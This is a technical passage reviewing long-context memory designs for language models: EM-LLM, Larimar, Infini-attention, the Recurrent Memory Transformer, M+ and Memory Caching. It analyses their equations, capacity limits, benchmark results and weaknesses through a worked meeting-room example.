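Xiao and colleagues also tried blocks of 32, 64, 128 and 256 tokens. The best size differed between tasks, because the natural unit was a pair of linked codes in one task and a single number in another. They concluded that any fixed rule for dividing text was likely to be suboptimal and suggested dividing it dynamically.

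### EM-LLM: boundaries at improbable tokens

EM-LLM does this with an idea from psychology, that people divide experience into events at moments when their predictions fail. Fountas, Benfeghoul and colleagues (2024), in *Human-like Episodic Memory for Infinite Context LLMs*, apply it to the probabilities that a language model computes anyway. Token *x_t* becomes a candidate boundary if its surprise, the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave it, exceeds a threshold *T*:

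$$-\log P(x_t\mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1})>T,\qquad T=\mu+\gamma\sigma$$

The mean μ and standard deviation σ come from the surprise of recent tokens, so the threshold adapts to the text. γ sets how many standard deviations above the mean a token's surprise must be to mark a boundary. If μ is 2, σ is 2.5 and γ is 1, the threshold is 4.5. A token with probability 0.2 has a surprise of 1.6, which falls below the threshold, while one with probability 0.005 has a surprise of 5.3 and marks a boundary.

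The meeting-room example shows a weakness of this rule. When Ben writes "the meeting is in room 30", Ana's message is still in the window, so the model predicts "12" after "room". The candidate boundary falls just before the improbable token "30", which puts Ben's name and the word "meeting" in one event and the room number in the next.

A refinement step can repair this. The software treats the tokens as points in a network and the dot product of two tokens' keys as the strength *A_ij* of the link between them. It then moves each boundary back towards the previous one, to the position that best separates groups of similar tokens. The measure that worked best is modularity, which compares the links inside each group with what one would expect by chance:

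$$f_M=\frac{1}{4m}\sum_{i,j}\left[A_{ij}-\frac{s_i s_j}{2m}\right]\delta(c_i,c_j)$$

Here *s_i* is the sum of token *i*'s links, *m* is the total link strength, and δ is 1 when two tokens belong to the same event and 0 otherwise. For example, if four tokens have links of 1 between the first two and between the last two, and 0.1 between all other pairs, then each token's links sum to 1.2 and 2*m* is 4.8. The chance level for any pair is therefore 1.44/4.8 = 0.3. A cut in the middle gives a modularity of about 0.17, and a cut after the first or third token gives about −0.06, so the software cuts in the middle. If the keys in Ben's message resemble one another more than they resemble the preceding text, the same calculation moves the boundary back to the start of the message.

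Using surprise to set event boundaries adds little to the running time. Fountas and colleagues measured 1.40 seconds for InfLLM to process 512 tokens, 1.57 seconds with surprise boundaries, and 2.27 seconds when those boundaries were also refined.

### Retrieval by similarity and by closeness in time

EM-LLM represents each event by its most influential tokens, as InfLLM does. Retrieval then has three steps, which each layer of the network carries out for itself:

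1. The software finds the events whose representative tokens best match the current query and puts them in a *similarity buffer*.
2. It puts the events just before and after each of these into a *contiguity buffer*, a queue from which older entries drop out as new ones arrive.
3. The layer attends to both buffers, the most recent text and the first 128 tokens of the input, which help to keep attention stable.

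The contiguity buffer imitates a well-established effect in human recall. When people recall a list of words in any order, they tend to follow one word with another they studied at about the same time, more often a later one than an earlier one. The buffer would also help if refinement failed to rejoin the two halves of Ben's message, since retrieving either half would bring in the other. But it takes up space that the similarity buffer could use, and results were best when it was no larger than the similarity buffer.

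Closeness in time affects which events the model can attend to but does not indicate which came first, because EM-LLM adopts InfLLM's fixed position for everything it retrieves. The stored values might still carry a trace of when the network computed them. *Temporal Context Reinstatement Drives Episodic-Like Order Memory in Long-Context Language Models* reports such a signal in models with full attention. However, *Evaluating Models of Naturalistic Episodic Memory* (Pink, Saxena and Toneva, 2025) found that EM-LLM performed at chance at ordering passages from a whole novel.

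EM-LLM patches the attention layers of a language model without retraining it, and it never deletes an event. For a model with 32 key-value heads, a million tokens need 488 GB, which the software moves to ordinary memory or disk until a layer needs it. The context is unlimited in the sense that storage can keep growing.

### EM-LLM's results

Fountas and colleagues compared EM-LLM with InfLLM on five base models, using ∞-Bench and LongBench, a collection of 15 tasks on long texts. For each model, the best version of EM-LLM had a higher LongBench average than InfLLM, by 0.2 to 1.8 points out of 100. Fountas and colleagues emphasize improvements of up to 40% on single tasks. The 40% improvement was with the small model Phi-3, whose accuracy at finding a passage rose from 7.5 to 10.5 in the best of four versions. Other gains were larger in absolute terms. With Llama 3.1 8B, for example, accuracy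 at looking up a code in a long list rose from 81 to 96.8. With Llama 3, however, EM-LLM did slightly worse than InfLLM on ∞-Bench as a whole.

The larger claim is that EM-LLM beats the full-context baseline, the same model attending to the entire text. With Llama 3.1 8B, the LongBench averages are 51.6 for EM-LLM, 39.3 for full context and 36.4 for RAG. The averages hide an odd pattern in the separate tasks:

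| LongBench task | RAG | Full context | InfLLM | EM-LLM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifying questions (TREC) | 22.5 | 4.5 | 71.0 | 71.5 |
| Summarising chats (SAMSum) | 7.6 | 8.7 | 43.7 | 43.3 |
| Completing code (LCC) | 13.2 | 19.3 | 65.8 | 67.5 |
| Completing code across files (RepoBench-P) | 18.7 | 18.3 | 62.6 | 64.3 |
| Mean of the other eleven tasks | 44.1 | 49.0 | 47.5 | 47.9 |

EM-LLM's lead over full context comes entirely from the tasks in the first four rows. Full context is slightly ahead on the other eleven tasks, and it scores higher on five of the six question-answering tasks and ties on the sixth. Event boundaries cannot explain the four large gaps, since InfLLM uses fixed blocks and does about as well as EM-LLM on those tasks.

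Fountas and colleagues attribute the advantage to attention that spreads too thinly over a long text. This explanation does not fit the table well, because RAG puts only five short passages in the window and fails on the same four tasks. A difference in set-up seems a more likely cause, perhaps in how the researchers prompted the models. They ran the full-context model through an online service and EM-LLM on their own machines.

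EM-LLM shows that a model can handle long texts with a small attention window. It roughly matches full-context attention on most tasks while attending to about 8,000 tokens at a time, and it found a hidden passkey without error in texts of up to 5.12 million tokens. The word "episodic" in the paper's title suggests more than these results show.

### Do the boundaries match the ones people perceive?

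Fountas and colleagues ran transcripts of three podcasts through language models and compared the models' event boundaries with those listeners had marked. Boundaries based on surprise were closer to the listeners' than fixed cuts were, and InfLLM's fixed blocks did worse than random cuts. The events listeners marked were also more cohesive than random stretches of text, as measured by the similarity of the tokens' keys.

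The abstract overstates the result by reporting "strong correlations" between the two sets of boundaries. The researchers measured the distance between two smoothed distributions of boundaries, and they mention in an appendix that standard correlation showed very little difference between the methods. They also chose as many human boundaries as the model had produced, so the comparison tests where the boundaries fall but not whether the model divides a story into as many events as people do.

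EM-LLM's abstract mentions Bayesian surprise, but its threshold uses surprisal, the negative log probability of each word. Bayesian surprise measures how much a word changes the predictions about what comes next. An unusual surname has high surprisal but may change the predictions very little, whereas "suddenly" may have low surprisal but change them a lot. *Bayesian surprise predicts human event segmentation in story listening* (Kumar, Goldstein and colleagues, 2023), the source of the podcast data, tested both measures against human event boundaries and found that the boundaries went with rises in Bayesian surprise and not with surprisal.

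Prediction error may not be the only trigger for event boundaries in people. *Multiple event segmentation mechanisms in the human brain* also considers uncertainty about what will happen next. The two are hard to separate because they tend to rise and fall together in everyday activity.

Dividing memory into events has spread despite these doubts. Benfeghoul and colleagues (2025), in *Hierarchical Episodic Memory in LLMs via Multi-Scale Event Organization*, give attention heads separate event boundaries, so that short events nest inside longer ones. Several assistants that store their records as text also divide conversations into events. *ES-Mem* (2026) looks for changes of topic and intent, because fixed-size memory units fragment events. *LycheeMemory V2* (2026) places boundaries using surprise, drops in cohesion and the length of the current segment. *HiMem* (2026) starts a new episode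 when the topic changes or something surprising happens, such as a shift in the speaker's emotion or intent, and reports better retrieval than when dividing by topic alone.

### Larimar: a passage as one vector

EM-LLM keeps every token of an event. Larimar, which Das, Chaudhury and colleagues (2024), in *Larimar*, developed mostly at IBM, keeps a single vector per passage and merges the vectors into one matrix. The matrix *M* has 512 rows, or slots, of 768 numbers each. It works as follows:

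1. **Encode.** A version of BERT turns a passage into a vector *z* of 768 numbers. The training passages were 64 tokens long.
2. **Address.** The software computes weights *w* = *zM₀*†, which say how to combine the slots of a starting memory *M₀*, learned in training, to come as close as possible to *z*. The symbol † stands for the pseudoinverse, a matrix that gives the least-squares answer when no exact one exists.
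3. **Write.** With the passages stacked as the rows of *Z* and their weights as the rows of *W₀*, the software finds the memory that best reproduces all the passages from their addresses, by minimising ‖*Z* − *W₀M*‖². The solution is *M* = *W₀*†*Z*, which takes one calculation and no gradient steps.
4. **Read.** The encoder turns a question into a vector, the software computes its weights from the current memory, and those weights mix the slots into a single output vector.
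5. **Decode.** A learned matrix converts that vector into keys and values for every layer of a decoder, either GPT-2 Large or GPT-J. The decoder attends to them as though they came from earlier text.

Larimar's encoder, memory and decoder learn together, mainly by reconstructing passages from the memory. Larimar uses least squares to calculate directly what to write to memory, so its network does not have to learn how to write, unlike the controllers in the Neural Turing Machine and the DNC.

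To add passages later, or remove them, the software keeps a second matrix *C* that records how heavily the stored passages use each slot. Both change together:

$$C_i=C_{i-1}+\alpha_i W_i^{\top}W_i,\qquad M_i=M_{i-1}+\alpha_i C_i^{-1}W_i^{\top}(Z_i-W_iM_{i-1})$$

The term in brackets is the difference between the new content and what the memory already returns at that address. The update writes a passage when α = 1 and removes one when α = −1, leaving the least-squares solution for everything except the removed passage. Removal requires finding the passage's original address again, so the software computes addresses from a reference memory that stays fixed.

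### Editing and forgetting with Larimar

Das and colleagues mainly tested Larimar on fact editing. CounterFact, a benchmark of false statements, checks whether a model adopts a new "fact", applies it when the wording changes and leaves related facts alone. Larimar with GPT-J scored 99.6%, 88.4% and 80.4% on these three measures. ROME, which locates a fact in a model's weights and alters them, scored 99.9%, 99.1% and 78.9%. Larimar was weaker with new wordings but took 1.7 seconds per edit, compared with 13.9 for ROME.

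The score for leaving related facts alone depends on a separate detector, which compares each question with a list of everything written so far and bypasses the memory if nothing is close. Without the detector, the score fell from 80.4% to 13.7% because the memory also influenced answers to unrelated questions. The matrix has a fixed size, but the detector's list grows with each new fact, so the system as a whole grows too.

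The smaller Larimar could forget one fact and still recall nearly all the others when its memory matrix held no more facts than it had slots. The researchers wrote 512 facts from CounterFact into 512 slots, then replaced one with "unknown". The model then recalled the removed fact 0.1% of the time and the others 99.7% of the time. With 1,024 facts in the same 512 slots, recall of the others fell to 79%, and to 52% on a second set of facts.

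The long-context test was small by today's standards. Das and colleagues took facts from CNN's summaries of 2021 to 2023, wrote them to a series of memories, and read from these repeatedly until the results fitted into one memory. With 64 facts, Mistral 7B, an open model with a window of 8,192 tokens, recalled 98% from its context window, while the smaller Larimar recalled 89%. With 256 facts, which took up about 7,400 tokens in Mistral's window, Mistral recalled 42% and Larimar 86%. Larimar's advantage was over the models of early 2024. In the EM-LLM experiments, Llama 3.1 8B, a later model similar in size to Mistral, found 92.6% of the codes it was looking for in far longer texts, using full context alone.

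### Two messages with nearly the same address

In Larimar, the three meeting-room messages can have exactly the same address. In several of the editing tests, the software computes the address from the opening of a statement and stores the completion there. Ana's, Ben's and the model's messages all open with "The meeting is in room".

Suppose the memory has one slot and the content is just the room number. Writing 12 gives a memory of 12. Writing 30 at the same address raises *C* to 2 and changes the memory to 12 + ½(30 − 12) = 21. Writing 45 gives 21 + ⅓(45 − 21) = 29, which is the average of the three numbers but wasn't in any of the messages. The result would be the same if the messages arrived in the opposite order. In a real Larimar the content is a vector, so the decoder would receive a blend of the three messages and might output any of the three room numbers or none of them.

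Addresses that almost coincide cause a different problem. Suppose there are two slots, with Ana's address at (1, 0) and Ben's at (0.995, 0.1). Least squares can now fit both messages exactly, but only by storing 12 in the first slot and 180.6 in the second. A question whose address is halfway between the two gets 0.9975 × 12 + 0.05 × 180.6, which is again 21. Because the number in the second slot is so large, any small change in wording shifts the answer by a large amount.

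Das and colleagues' second addressing method gives each slot a weight that falls steeply with the distance between the question's vector and the slot's reference vector. At the setting they used for long sequences of edits, a reference vector just 1% further away than another gets less than a ten-thousandth of its weight. The memory then returns one message instead of a blend, but which one depends on the wording of the question.

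Their own tests show the effect on ordinary facts. When the memory held 20 facts in ten wordings each, the least-squares method answered 94% of questions in new wordings. With 200 facts in one wording each, its accuracy fell to 33%, compared with 69% for the second method. The second method's errors came mainly from questions whose nearest reference vector belonged to a different fact.

EM-LLM stores Ana's and Ben's messages in separate events. A question about the room matches both, so both enter the window if there is space. The layer's softmax may still blend them during reading, as in any transformer, but the originals remain stored, so a better question, such as one that mentions Ben, can separate them later. Larimar blends the messages when it writes them to memory, so no later question can separate them.

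### What "episodic" means in the two papers

*Learning to Remember* (2026), a survey of memory in language models, recommends that an episodic store hold event-level traces together with their time, participants, source and task context. It also warns against mistaking a key-value cache for durable memory.

Fountas and colleagues define episodic memory in a language model as "the organised, event-based collection of past key-value pairs". By this definition, EM-LLM has episodic memory by construction. Their 2025 conference version has a more modest title, *Human-inspired Episodic Memory for Infinite Context LLMs*. In the office example, EM-LLM can answer the question about content because it keeps particular events from a single reading, with the surrounding text. It can answer the question about source if a retrieved event includes the speaker's name or turn marker, which refinement and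 the contiguity buffer both make more likely. For the question about order, it has only words such as "Monday" in the text and whatever trace remains in the stored values. Its store is a key-value cache on cheaper hardware and works only with the weights that produced it.

Das and colleagues base their claim for Larimar on an analogy with the brain, in which the hippocampus learns quickly from single experiences and the cortex slowly learns general patterns. In Larimar, the matrix takes the first role and the decoder the second. Like episodic memory, Larimar can learn from a single exposure. But Das and colleagues describe a training "episode" as order-invariant, and the matrix is meant to hold the current set of facts. It keeps a date or speaker only if the passage includes it and the encoder preserves it in the passage's single vector. If the office used Larimar's editing procedure to replace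 room 12 with room 30, the memory would give the right room but keep no record that Ana had announced room 12.

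## Unlimited context with a memory of fixed size

Larimar's matrix stays the same size however many passages the software writes to it. Other designers have applied this idea to running text and often call the result "infinite context". EM-LLM's paper uses the phrase for a store that can grow until disk space runs out. In its stricter sense, the phrase means unlimited input with a memory that never grows.

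### Unlimited input, limited recall

In the strict sense, a model has infinite context if it can process input of any length with a bounded memory and a bounded amount of computation per token. Zhou (2026), in *The Impossibility Triangle of Long-Context Modeling*, calls these two conditions compactness and efficiency. An ordinary transformer meets neither, because its cache gains an entry with every token and each new token attends to all the entries. A recurrent model meets both. It computes a new state from the old state and the next token, then discards the token:

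$$s_t=F(s_{t-1},x_t)$$

A model with a fixed-size memory can recall only a limited amount, however much text it reads. A state of *B* bits can take at most 2^*B* different values. If there are more than 2^*B* possible texts, at least two of them must leave the model in the same state, and it will then treat any later question the same way whichever of the two it read.

Suppose each of the three meeting-room messages names a different one of 100 rooms and comes from Ana, Ben or the model. There are 100 × 99 × 98 ways to list the rooms in order and 27 ways to assign the speakers, or about 26 million combinations, so a memory needs 25 bits to distinguish them all. A memory that keeps only the set of rooms needs 18. A model that has to compress its context can therefore save 7 bits by dropping the order and the speakers.

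An exact record of a list of facts also needs memory that grows with the list. If it holds *n* independent values, each from a vocabulary of *V* tokens, it takes *n* log₂ *V* bits. *Separations in the Representational Capabilities of Transformers and Recurrent Architectures* (2024) shows that a recurrent model needs a state of at least *N/p* numbers, stored at *p* bits each, to look up any one of *N* items. According to *RNNs are not Transformers (Yet)* (2024), step-by-step reasoning of any length does not help if the memory grows more slowly than the input, because the model cannot recover text it no longer stores.

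Zhou presents the result as a triangle whose third corner is recall in proportion to the length of the text, and holds that a model can have any two but not all three. On Zhou's own definitions, the conflict seems simpler. The counting argument doesn't depend on the computation per token, so a bounded state alone rules out recall in proportion to length, however much computation the model uses.

Colaco and Lahjouji (2026), in *What to Keep, What to Forget*, derive a lower bound on the error rate of any memory of *B* bits, for an answer *Y* to a question *Q*:

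$$P_e\ \ge\ \frac{H(Y\mid Q)-B-1}{\log|\mathcal Y|}$$

Here *H(Y|Q)* is the number of bits in the answer and |𝒴| is the number of possible answers. This bound is weak for lookup, because it takes effect only when a single answer holds more bits than the whole memory. The memory must also be ready for every question, which is harder. Colaco and Lahjouji put the extra memory needed when the question isn't known in advance at *H(Q)*, the uncertainty about which question will come. For 1,000 equally likely questions, that is only 10 bits. But if the 1,000 answers are independent, the memory has to hold all of them instead of one, which takes 1,000 times as much space.

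### From cached segments to memory tokens

Transformer-XL (2019) splits a text into segments and processes them one at a time. Each layer caches its vectors from the previous segment so that the next segment can attend to them. These vectors already contain information from the segment before, so information can travel back about one segment per layer, or roughly *N × l* tokens with *N* tokens per segment and *l* layers. The Compressive Transformer (2019) adds a second cache for compressed versions of the vectors that leave the first. This extends the reach, but the model still eventually discards the oldest material.

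Both designs satisfy the strict definition of infinite context, but so does any model that forgets everything outside a sliding window. People usually also want the beginning of the text to be able to affect the end.

Bulatov, Kuratov and Burtsev (2022), in *Recurrent Memory Transformer*, make this possible with a small number of memory tokens, which are vectors that do not stand for any word. The software places the same *m* memory tokens at both ends of each segment:

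$$[\,\text{mem}_\tau\,;\ \text{segment}_\tau\,;\ \text{mem}_\tau\,]\ \xrightarrow{\ \text{transformer}\ }\ [\,\text{read}\,;\ \text{output}\,;\ \text{write}\,],\qquad \text{mem}_{\tau+1}=\text{write}$$

The segment's tokens can attend to the first group of memory tokens to read what earlier segments left. The last group can attend to the whole segment to gather new material, and its output vectors become the memory for the next segment. The rest of the transformer stays the same. The network learns what to write through gradients that flow back through earlier segments. These experiments use at most four earlier segments because each one takes up more graphics memory.

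Bulatov and colleagues tested this by having models copy a sequence. When they cut 360 tokens of input and output into more and more segments, Transformer-XL fell to the level of a model with no memory, while the Recurrent Memory Transformer still copied perfectly. When they then fixed the size of the memory and lengthened the sequence, the Recurrent Memory Transformer's accuracy began to decline after 720 tokens, as one would expect once its memory was full.

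### Infini-attention

*Leave No Context Behind* (Munkhdalai, Faruqui and Gopal, 2024) introduced Infini-attention, which gives every attention head a fixed-size memory made from the keys and values the head already computes. The design, developed at Google, became the best-known attempt at infinite context in a transformer.

Ordinary attention weights each value by exp(*q·k*). Linear attention, an older technique that Infini-attention builds on, uses σ(*q*)·σ(*k*) instead, where σ is a function applied to each number separately. Because σ(*q*) is a common factor, the software can add up the terms involving keys and values before it knows the query, and then needs only the sums. Infini-attention uses ELU + 1 for σ, which gives *x* + 1 for positive *x* and *eˣ* for negative *x*, so the result is always above zero.

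Each head keeps a matrix *M*, with a row for each number in a key and a column for each number in a value, and a vector *z*. The text arrives in segments of 2,048 tokens, and for each segment the head does the following:

1. **Attend locally.** It computes ordinary attention within the segment, which gives *A*_dot.
2. **Read.** It uses the segment's queries *Q* to read from the memory that earlier segments left:

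$$A_{\text{mem}}=\frac{\sigma(Q)\,M_{s-1}}{\sigma(Q)\,z_{s-1}}$$

3. **Mix.** It combines the two results with a gate that has one learned number β per head:

$$A=\mathrm{sigmoid}(\beta)\,A_{\text{mem}}+(1-\mathrm{sigmoid}(\beta))\,A_{\text{dot}}$$

4. **Write.** It adds the segment's keys *K* and values *V* to the memory, then discards them:

$$M_s=M_{s-1}+\sigma(K)^{\top}V,\qquad z_s=z_{s-1}+\sum_t\sigma(K_t)$$

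The division by *z* in the second step makes the weights on the stored values sum to one, as softmax does in ordinary attention.

In the delta-rule variant, the head first reads what the memory already returns for each new key, and writes only the difference:

$$M_s=M_{s-1}+\sigma(K)^{\top}\!\left(V-\frac{\sigma(K)\,M_{s-1}}{\sigma(K)\,z_{s-1}}\right)$$

The test model had 12 layers with 8 heads each and vectors of 128 numbers, so its memory took 12 × 8 × 128 × 129 numbers, or about 1.6 million. At 16 bits per number, that is 25 million bits, enough in principle for about 1.5 million random tokens from Llama's vocabulary. The memory's size alone therefore doesn't rule out good recall from a text of a million tokens, but the way the matrix stores information imposes tighter limits.

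### How many keys a matrix can hold

Once a *d × d* matrix returns the right values for *d* linearly independent keys, its output for every other key is fixed. Any other key is a linear combination of those *d* keys, and because matrix multiplication is linear, the matrix must return the same combination of their values. For example, given the key *k* = 0.6*k*₁ + 0.8*k*₂, it returns 0.6*v*₁ + 0.8*v*₂ under any write rule, even if that is the wrong value for *k*.

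The plain sum of key-value products is stricter still. Schlag, Irie and Schmidhuber (2021), in *Linear Transformers Are Secretly Fast Weight Programmers*, point out that the stored pairs interfere unless their keys are orthogonal, meaning that their dot products are zero. Reading with key *k_j* gives

$$\sum_i v_i\,(k_i\cdot k_j)=v_j\,(k_j\cdot k_j)+\sum_{i\ne j}v_i\,(k_i\cdot k_j)$$

and the last term vanishes only if every other key is orthogonal to *k_j*. There is room for at most *d* orthogonal vectors in *d* dimensions. An Infini-attention head with keys of 128 numbers writes 2,048 of them in its first segment, 16 times as many as it can keep apart. Since σ never gives exactly zero, even two keys always overlap slightly.

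In the office example, suppose each key has two numbers and each value is a room number. After σ, Ana's key is (1, 0) and Ben's is (0, 1), though σ can only approach these values. Writing rooms 12 and 30 gives *M* = (12, 30) and *z* = (1, 1), and each key returns the right room. The model's guess is then written with the key (0.6, 0.8) and the value 45. Two dimensions allow only two independent keys, so this one must overlap with the others. The memory becomes *M* = (39, 66) and *z* = (1.6, 1.8). Ana's key now returns 39 ÷ 1.6 = 24.4, Ben's returns 36.7 and the guess's returns 31.8, none of which matches a room that was written.

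This limit applies to exact recall, and a language model can often manage with approximate recall. Choosing one token out of 128,000 takes about 17 bits, whereas a value vector of 128 numbers holds 2,048 bits at 16 bits per number. A vector recalled with some error may still be close enough to the right one, and different heads can store different things. The number of useful memories can therefore exceed *d*, but each added memory increases the interference between them.

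### Why a plain sum loses the order of events

Unrolled over the whole text, Infini-attention's plain write rule is

$$M=\sum_i\sigma(k_i)^{\top}v_i,\qquad z=\sum_i\sigma(k_i)$$

Addition gives the same total in any order, so the memory is the same whether Ana's pair is added before or after Ben's. If all three messages share the key 1, as they might when the question is just "which room?", then *M* = 12 + 30 + 45 = 87 and *z* = 3. The read returns 87/3 = 29, the same average that Larimar's matrix gave.

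The memory can preserve order only if the keys or values carry it. Munkhdalai and colleagues deliberately keep order out of the keys by adding position encodings only after the head has read from and written to the memory, so that the memory holds "only global contextual information". The values might carry some of it, because in the higher layers a value already reflects the nearby text, which may include the word "Monday", and whatever the layers below read from their own memories. But this depends on what the network learns, and the write rule doesn't guarantee it.

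The delta rule does depend on order, in a limited way. In the version that Schlag and colleagues recommend, which scales each key so that its numbers sum to one, a write at full strength replaces the old value. The memory returns 12 on Monday, 30 on Wednesday and 45 on Thursday. It now reflects only the latest message, which in this case is the model's guess, so it can't be used to find which room came first.

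Infini-attention combines the delta rule with division by the running total *z*, which can also make the answer too small. If each message falls in its own segment, the second write changes *M* from 12 to 30 while *z* rises to 2, so the memory returns 15 on Wednesday. The third write brings *M* to 60 and *z* to 3, and the memory returns 20. Even writing room 12 twice would halve the answer to 6. Schlag and colleagues had warned in 2021 that this normalisation does not balance what the delta rule writes against what it removes. Real values are vectors, and a network may learn to work with a vector that has the right direction but half the proper length. If the three messages fall in the same segment, which is likely for a short conversation, the head compares all of them with the old memory and adds the differences together, so their order has no effect under the delta rule either.

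### Infini-attention's results and a failed reproduction

Munkhdalai and colleagues compared small models on books and mathematics papers. On books, Infini-attention reached a perplexity of 9.65 with a memory 114 times smaller than that of Memorizing Transformers, which reached 11.37 with 65,000 stored tokens. On mathematics papers, Infini-attention reached 2.24 and Memorizing Transformers 2.26. The Recurrent Memory Transformer did worse than both models on both datasets. Using the delta rule in Infini-attention made almost no difference.

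The result that drew the most attention came from a test of finding a passkey hidden in filler text. The researchers put Infini-attention into an existing language model with a billion weights, continued its training on inputs of 4,000 tokens, and then trained it for 400 steps on passkey examples of 5,000 tokens. With the delta rule, the model found the passkey every time in texts of a million tokens, whether it was near the start, the middle or the end.

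The extrapolation is impressive, but the task requires little memory. The filler repeats the same few sentences, so a million tokens of it contain little more information than a paragraph. The model has to keep one unusual item and was trained on exactly that kind of item. Before the 400 steps, the delta-rule version found between 5% and 13% of passkeys at the start or middle of the text, even at 32,000 tokens.

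In a third test, a model with eight billion parameters summarised books of up to 500,000 tokens. It scored 18.5 overall for word overlap with reference summaries, compared with 17.2 for the best earlier system, and its score rose as it received more of each book. The earlier systems used much smaller models, and the test had no full-context baseline, so it is hard to know how much the memory contributed.

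Hugging Face's *A failed experiment* (2024) describes an attempt to reproduce the method. The engineers first trained a model of 200 million weights from scratch, then moved to Llama 3 8B, which could not find a passkey in an earlier segment. About 95% of the gates were near 0.5, so nearly every head took about half its output from memory whether or not that was useful. The training settings caused this. The engineers calculated that β could move by at most 0.03 during the whole run, which would keep every gate within 0.01 of 0.5.

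Hugging Face's researchers raised the learning rate for the gates, but a small model with two segments still found every passkey in the second segment and none in the first. They then removed weight decay, which pulls weights towards zero, and trained on 16 short segments instead of two to four. The gates spread out between 0 and 1, and the model could sometimes repeat details from earlier segments. The researchers still judged the method too unreliable, and reported that recall got worse each time the memory compressed another segment. They recommended established ways of extending ordinary attention instead.

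The two accounts conflict less than the title suggests. Hugging Face reports no special training on passkeys, and Google's model also mostly failed without it. Together, the results suggest that a network can learn to carry one distinctive item through a compressive memory if it is trained on that task, and that general training on text does not easily teach this.

A third group found a small benefit but gave a doubtful explanation for its limits. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Limits of Compressive Memory*, trained models with 300 million weights on web pages whose median length was 418 tokens. Since each segment had 1,024 tokens, the memory was seldom used during training. After 500 further steps of training on passkey retrieval, Infini-attention found 45% of passkeys at the very start of a 16,384-token text, compared with 14% for the model without the memory. Both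 models found none at any other depth tested. Huang and colleagues attribute these failures to repeated compression. But both models also missed passkeys at the very end of the text, which local attention should find without the memory, so something else must have gone wrong too.

### Deciding what to keep before the question arrives

A fixed-size state has to drop material before anyone asks about it. Park and Yang (2026), in *When Less Memory Helps*, tested whether recurrent models can use a hint about what will matter. They gave models a list of short fictional biographies and then asked about one person. In some runs, they also gave that person's name before the list.

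Among the language models tested, only RWKV-7, a recurrent model with a fixed-size state, made reliable use of the hint, mostly by matching words. Telling the largest version to remember a person raised recall of that person by 46 points, but telling it to ignore the person still raised recall by 35. Fine-tuning raised recall with a hint from 8% to 97% on a list of 256 biographies, though the model still relied mainly on exact matches.

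Park and Yang also trained small models from scratch on random key-value records. With 1,024 records, RWKV-7 recalled 95% when it was given the key in advance and 7.5% when it was not. A transformer recalled them all either way. The RWKV-7 state had 16,384 numbers, or about 262,000 bits at 16 bits each. If a key and a value took 17 bits each, all 1,024 records would need only about 35,000 bits. The counting argument therefore gives an upper limit that trained models may not come near. Zhou also found that measured recall stayed below the theoretical limit.

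An office assistant rarely gets such a hint. On Monday, nobody knows that someone will ask on Friday who first named a room. The natural remedy is to keep everything, but then the memory no longer has a fixed size.

### M+: keeping the overflow

Wang, Krotov and colleagues (2025) built M+ on Llama 3.1 8B. It extends an earlier design called MemoryLLM, which keeps a fixed pool of memory vectors in every layer. MemoryLLM compresses each chunk of 512 tokens into 256 new vectors and deletes 256 old ones at random to make room. With a pool of 10,240, each vector has a 2.5% chance of deletion per chunk, so about half the vectors from any passage are gone after 27 chunks, or 14,000 tokens.

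M+ moves the deleted vectors to a second store in ordinary memory, outside the graphics processor. Each vector carries an "age". The system uses the store as follows:

1. One small network turns each stored vector into a short key, and another turns the current text's internal vectors into queries.
2. In each layer, the software fetches the 2,560 stored vectors whose keys best match the queries.
3. It sorts them by age and places them beside the pool, so that the model attends to 12,800 memory vectors in all.

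The sorting matters for order memory. Unlike InfLLM and Memorizing Transformers, M+ presents what it retrieves in chronological order. If the three meeting-room messages came from different chunks, M+ would still present them in sequence, but it has no corresponding label for the speaker.

To measure how long information lasted, Wang and colleagues gave the model a short passage, then unrelated passages, then a question about the first one. MemoryLLM lost the answer within 20,000 tokens, while M+ could still use it after 160,000. Some of this gain came from a newer base model and longer training, since a version with both but without the new store lasted to about 50,000 tokens on one set of questions and 30,000 on another. The retriever found about 30% of the vectors that held the answer, compared with 3% for a random choice. On texts that fit in a 16,000-token window, plain Llama 3.1 8B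 scored higher on average than M+ (35.8 against 32.8).

M+ compresses less than it appears to. One memory vector has 4,096 numbers in each of 32 layers, or 262 kB at two bytes per number. Every two tokens of text produce one such vector, so each token takes up 131 kB, the same as in Llama 3.1 8B's ordinary key-value cache. M+ does save graphics memory. It needs 18 GB if it also moves the pool out between uses, while a smaller Llama model with a window of 128,000 tokens needs 30 GB. The store holds at most 150,000 vectors per layer and then deletes the oldest, so a text of more than about 300,000 tokens would start to lose its beginning.

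### Memory Caching: snapshots of the state

*Memory Caching* (Behrouz, Li and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar remedy to recurrent models. The model processes a text in segments, and the software saves a snapshot of the model's state after each one. When a query arrives, the model reads from the current state and the snapshots.

Simply adding these reads together would achieve little if the memory is a matrix. The result would be

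$$M_t\,q+\sum_i M^{(i)}q=\Bigl(M_t+\sum_i M^{(i)}\Bigr)q$$

which is a read from a single matrix of the original size. Behrouz and colleagues therefore weight each snapshot by how well its segment matches the current token. They compute this from the dot product between a learned projection of the token and the average of the segment's vectors, followed by softmax. The weights change with every token, so the software can't add the snapshots up in advance and has to keep them all. A cheaper version reads only the few best-matching snapshots. A third averages the snapshots' weights into one temporary memory, which differs from the first only when the memory is a small neural network instead of a matrix.

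Memory Caching does not provide infinite context in the strict sense, because the number of snapshots grows with the text. A text of *L* tokens split into equal segments of *C* tokens needs *L/C* snapshots, and the work per token grows with that number. The method is close to ordinary attention when each segment is one token, and it reduces to the plain recurrent model when one segment covers the whole text. For a head with a 128 × 128 matrix, a snapshot holds 16,384 numbers, a quarter of the 65,536 in the keys and values of a 256-token segment. At 64 tokens per segment, the two take the same space.

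Behrouz and colleagues tested the method on several recurrent models, including Titans, whose memory is a small network that keeps training during use. On a set of question-answering and extraction tasks, Titans averaged 31.8 alone and 40.5 with weighted snapshots, while a transformer scored 41.0. On finding a long random identifier in 16,000 tokens, snapshots raised Titans from 21.2 to 32.2, while the transformer scored 40.8. The models were small, with at most 1.3 billion weights. They also state that every version with snapshots improved on its base model on LongBench, but in their own table Titans fell from 37.1 to 14.8 at classifying questions and from 11.8 to 3.1 at summarising news.

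Other recent recurrent designs also divide into those that keep only a fixed state and those that add a separate cache. Zhoubian and colleagues list several from 2026, such as Kalman Linear Attention, that improve the rule for updating a fixed state. The counting argument also applies to these. Zhoubian and colleagues also list HAM, which keeps a recurrent state and adds key-value pairs to a separate cache when a measure of surprise is high.

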